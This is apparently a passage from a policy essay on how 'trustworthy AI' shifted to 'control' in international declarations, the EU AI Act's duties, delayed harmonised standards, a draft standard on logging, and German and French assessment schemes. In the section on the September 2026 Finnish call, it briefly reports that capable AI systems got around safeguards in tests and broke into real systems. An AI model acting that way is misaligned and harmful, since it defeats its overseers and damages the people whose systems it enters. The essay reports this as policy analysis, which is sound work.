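The G7 published its principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers on the day Biden signed his order, and both the G7 and the order used the words "safe, secure and trustworthy". Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, governments focused mainly on the risks of the most advanced models. The Seoul declaration kept the three adjectives and put more weight on innovation and inclusion.

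Unlike at earlier summits, the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

A year later the United States did sign in New Delhi, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust", but doesn't define any of those adjectives. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safe" or "safety". Its main practical result on trustworthiness is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone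 may use but no one is required to.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His position was consistent with the declaration, which respects "national sovereignty" and creates no mechanism for governing AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, complained about much the same thing and dismissed the outcome as another round of voluntary promises.

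### "Trustworthy" gives way to "control"

By September 2026 some governments wanted more control over the most capable AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests and broken into real systems. The signatories asked companies for testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The Finnish president's office listed 20 countries, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. Neither the United States nor China was on the Finnish list.

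The call doesn't contain the word "trustworthy". It uses "trusted" to describe the evaluation of AI, not AI itself, and asks for evaluators who can be trusted.

In November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which also omits the word "trustworthy". The signatories want "reliable AI systems", the wording Ryan had recommended on philosophical grounds, though nothing suggests that they had his argument in mind. They expect trust to come from independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. Britain signed this time, after refusing to sign in Paris the year before.

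The companies themselves also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Their promise on outside evaluation is weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which makes it easy for a reluctant company to avoid.

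The new vocabulary may partly reflect the scope of the two texts, which deal only with the most advanced models, whereas "trustworthy AI" has to cover everything from credit scoring to chatbots. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because Bletchley also concentrated on advanced models and still used the word "trustworthy". The contents have narrowed too. Neither text mentions privacy, discrimination or the environmental impact of AI, all of which were on the expert group's list. A government may reasonably want to deal first with the risk of an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers, but neither text addresses the harm to someone whose loan application a biased model has rejected.

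### A shared floor, or a word that commits nobody?

Supporters of the phrase can point out that the EU, OECD and NIST lists all include transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and some form of safety. A company that secretly lets a faulty program reject job applicants, and refuses to hear complaints, fails by all three. The OECD also says that the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States have used its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in laws and rules, and NIST adapted its own definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's. Companies can more easily follow laws across borders when those laws cover the same products. But these definitions describe AI systems, and governments have found it much harder to agree on what makes those systems trustworthy.

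The case for the sceptical reading rests on what signing commits a country to. Ninety countries endorsed trustworthy AI in New Delhi, where the text committed them to almost nothing. Twenty backed the call for mandatory testing when it appeared seven months later, and nine signed in Paris in November. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a summit host can collect signatures from whole delegations and the September call remained open to other leaders. Still, some of the most important absences are hard to explain by logistics, especially that of the United States, whose government had said openly that it opposed global governance.

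The American refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 seems to count against sceptics who say such declarations commit nobody, but the word "trustworthy" can't have been the obstacle. Trump had used it himself in 2020, and the same administration signed a text containing it a year after the refusal. The trouble was with what surrounded the word. The Paris text also called for inclusive and ethical AI, at a summit where Vance was arguing against regulation.

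These bodies therefore share a minimum list of subjects, and a regulator who asks a company about privacy or bias can cite almost any of the bodies in support. But their use of "trustworthy" has committed governments to do very little. The November declaration isn't legally binding either, though a journalist can ask OpenAI next year whether it has built the shutdown mechanism it promised. It is much harder to check whether a government has kept its word on New Delhi's "secure, trustworthy and robust AI".

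## What does the label require in law, standards and testing?

In the European Union, "trustworthy AI" has led to enforceable duties, although the main ones don't apply until December 2027. The technical standards that should explain how to meet these duties are mostly unfinished. Meanwhile, engineers in Germany and France have developed their own ways of testing for trustworthiness.

### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

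The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which Metzinger and Coeckelbergh criticised, promised an "ecosystem of trust", which in practice meant regulation. Officials had compared the expert group's seven requirements with existing law and found that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability or human oversight. They proposed compulsory rules for high-risk uses on those subjects, and on training data, robustness and accuracy. Under the proposal, makers of other AI could apply for a voluntary quality label.

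The Commission dropped the label from its proposal of April 2021 but kept the compulsory rules, which became the core of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 1 includes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, but the Act doesn't define "trustworthy". Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" for developers to apply when possible. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, so a company can break the law only by breaking an article. The articles cover some of the seven requirements much better than others.

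| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main duty for high-risk systems | How much became binding |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it (Article 14) | Most of it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Makers must find and reduce risks (Article 9) and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Most of it |
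| Privacy and data governance | Training data must be relevant and representative (Article 10) | Data quality; privacy stays mainly with data protection law |
| Transparency | Makers must explain the system's abilities and limits to the organisations using it (Article 13) | Much of it; other articles give some information to the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Makers must look for bias in their data and correct it (Article 10) | Bias and accessibility, but no measure of fairness |
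| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Very little |
| Accountability | Makers must keep technical documents and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Most of the record-keeping |

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article calling for everyone covered by the AI Act to make their best efforts to follow six principles, including environmental well-being. Negotiators later removed the article. The final Act encourages voluntary codes on sustainability and requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use. Articles 9 to 15 do not prohibit a job-screening program from wasting electricity.

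Lawmakers settled part of one conflict that the Guidelines had left to developers. To compare its error rates between ethnic groups, a bank has to know who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The bank may now make the comparison, but the law still doesn't specify which measure of fairness it should equalise.

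### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Article 9 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the maker assesses its own system and needs no outside check before selling it.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argued in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that EU lawmakers had confused acceptable risk with trustworthiness. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and found the EU's idea of trust too simple. Trust comes in degrees and changes with experience, whereas a system either passes or fails its assessment. Trust also depends on institutions, so someone whose benefit claim goes through a fraud-detection program may distrust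 the benefits office, however good the program is. The researchers concluded that the EU was overselling its law, and that people might still trust bad systems or distrust good ones.

The European Commission's publicity supports the charge of overselling. Its web page *AI Act* says the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", which no law can do.

There is still a good case for regulating risk. An inspector can ask for test results, and an authority can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, but it would be hard to fine a company for failing to deserve trust. Sorting systems by risk also means that makers of spam filters don't have to do the same paperwork as makers of surgical robots. A high-risk system that complies isn't labelled "trustworthy" but carries the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

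These replies don't address who judges the risk. When the maker of a credit-scoring system decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, the borrowers who bear it have no say in the decision.

### How a standard gets legal force

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI drafts a text, and the national bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, places a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

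From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to show that they meet those duties.

An international certificate doesn't have this effect. The Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the Act. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research centre, says that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is meant to protect people from the AI. For example, a bank that wrongly rejects a borrower loses a little business, but the borrower may lose a house.

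According to the brief, the standards should tell makers how to choose an accuracy threshold and what evidence to keep, rather than set a threshold for every system. This is stricter than the Guidelines' advice to give reasons, but it still leaves the first choice of threshold to the company.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would wait for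 the next version.

By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities. One sets out the competence professional AI ethicists need. The standards on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity were still drafts.

The exception was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The Parliament's researchers also list it as the only harmonised standard published so far. It therefore carries the presumption of compliance, but only for the Article 17 duty to run a quality management system. A company can now use it to show that it has organised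 its compliance work properly, but has no such standard to rely on for the accuracy of its product or the quality of its data.

Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Parliament's researchers say lawmakers adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but the regulation records that Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the 29 June date. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun.

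Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment delayed the first group by sixteen months and the second by a year. It also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

For some systems, the delay will last beyond those dates. If a company puts a system on the market before the duties for it begin, those duties apply only if someone later changes its design significantly. A bank could install a credit-scoring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and use it for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

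Critics who find the Act too strict are also dissatisfied with the changes. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they only gave the EU more time.

### Who writes the standards?

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it matters who drafts them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the names of the experts' employers and the minutes of their meetings.

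In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity". It said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, that its staff had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that it would check each finished standard before giving it legal effect. But it had also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for, so it couldn't say how many came from industry. Two journalists were able to count the industry members of the 2018 expert group, which wrote non-binding guidelines, whereas the committee's standards will carry legal weight.

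The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A "trustworthiness framework" about logging

One of the drafts, prEN 18229-1, is titled "AI trustworthiness framework". DIN, the German standards institute, still describes it on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as covering the "characteristics of trustworthiness" and a method for adapting them to particular uses. But the draft released for public comment in May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is subtitled "Part 1: Logging" and deals with automatic records of what an AI system does. Separate parts will cover transparency and human oversight.

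The draft defines 26 terms, including "hazard", "traceability" and "biometric probe". It doesn't define "trustworthiness", although ISO and IEC had defined it in 2020.

A provider, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system on the market, must build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. These events can include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status or data quality. They can also include expected changes that fail to happen, such as a sensor not reporting when it should. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise it in daily use.

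How much a provider must record depends on the harm its system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Systems that identify people at a distance, such as face-recognition cameras, need extra records of when they ran, which database they searched, what data went in and who reviewed the results.

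With good logs, an authority could determine whether a bank used the approved version of a credit model for its approved purpose, and perhaps notice that the model's accuracy had fallen. It couldn't tell from the logs whether the model is fair, and a separate draft deals with bias. The draft on logging also counts environmental damage as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

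The change of subject is probably an improvement, because an auditor can check whether a log exists and whether anyone could have tampered with it, but would struggle to check a general framework of characteristics. However, someone who sees that a product complies with the "AI trustworthiness framework" could easily conclude that it had passed a much broader test. The draft's catalogue entry lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

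### "Vertrauenswürdige KI" in Germany

The draft's German title uses the noun *Vertrauenswürdigkeit*, literally "worthiness of trust". German institutions had worked on *vertrauenswürdige KI* (trustworthy AI) for years before the draft appeared, partly because they hoped to sell it.

DIN and DKE, Germany's general and electrotechnical standards bodies, published a roadmap for AI standards in 2020 and a second edition in 2022. The second edition identifies 116 needs for standards and related work, from basic terms to medical AI. Both editions promote certification as a way to win trust, but the roadmap itself doesn't test AI systems.

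In 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute, published a catalogue for assessing individual AI systems. It has six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, assessors first ask how much damage a failure could do. Where the risk is more than slight, the developer has to set targets, measurable ones where possible, describe what it did to reach them and provide evidence. The assessors then weigh conflicts between headings. The bank would have to choose a measure of fairness and defend it before seeing whether it had passed, which makes it harder to pick whichever percentage looks best. The institute has tried the catalogue in pilot assessments with companies, which can show that the procedure is workable but not that systems which pass it do less harm.

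In 2022 VDE, the German electrical engineers' association, published VDE SPEC 90012, a specification for a label similar to the energy label on a fridge. A system gets separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Assessors base each grade on things they can observe, such as whether the developer documented where the training data came from. A buyer can see that a product does well on privacy but badly on transparency, which a single seal would not show. However, the specification sets no minimum, so a system with poor grades can still carry the label, and the label helps only if buyers look at the grades.

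In *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, the Dortmund sociologists Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) question whether the label marks a distinctive kind of AI or is a sales trick. They recall that the British parliament introduced "Made in Germany" to warn shoppers about supposedly inferior goods, and that it later became a mark of quality. One AI scientist they interviewed said that the trustworthy AI policy, if applied cleverly, gains time because it makes entering the market expensive for outsiders.

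*Trustworthy AI: AI made in Germany and Europe?* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2023) concludes that the aim is legitimate, but that politicians drove the debate more than developers did and that it had limited effect on practice. According to the paper, companies in a hurry to be first to market neglected ethics, and some recruitment software sold well despite evidence that it discriminated. One interviewee remarked that AI firms want to earn money and that ethics "comes from the outside". The two sociologists interviewed only 16 experts, all in Germany, and finished in March 2022, before VDE released its label and long before the AI Act became law. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that voluntary principles changed much, but they don't show whether binding duties will.

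### "IA de confiance" in France

In French, the draft standard is a *cadre de confiance pour l'IA*, a "framework of trust for AI". The French versions of the Guidelines and the AI Act instead use *digne de confiance*, "worthy of trust", which has a slightly different meaning. A *tiers de confiance* is a trusted third party, such as a notary who holds money during a house sale. The phrase describes the role that people have given the notary, whereas *digne de confiance* would mean that the notary deserves their trust. People can therefore use *IA de confiance* to mean AI that is trusted, or AI from a trusted supplier, without quite claiming that the trust is justified.

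France's main programme, Confiance.ai, took the shorter form for its name. It began in 2021, and the state provided part of its budget of about €45 million over four years. Thirteen companies and research institutes founded it, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and the computer science institute Inria, and it grew to around 50 partners. The partners wanted to put machine learning into products where failure is dangerous or expensive, such as aircraft, cars and power systems.

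The programme produced a step-by-step engineering method and a large collection of software tools, many of them open source. Engineers can use the tools to check training data, measure how well a model performs on distorted inputs, estimate the uncertainty of its outputs, and detect when it is working in conditions it wasn't built for. After the programme ended in 2024, a successor body, the European Trustworthy AI Association, took over maintaining and spreading the results.

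Partners tried the tools on their own problems. One task at Renault was to judge from photographs whether a weld on a car part was sound. An engineer can darken or blur the photographs to see when the model starts to make mistakes, and can inspect the weld to settle any doubt. Such tests give stronger evidence than a completed questionnaire, and they suit the programme's industrial aims. They help less with fairness, because inspecting a part can't show whether a model is fair.
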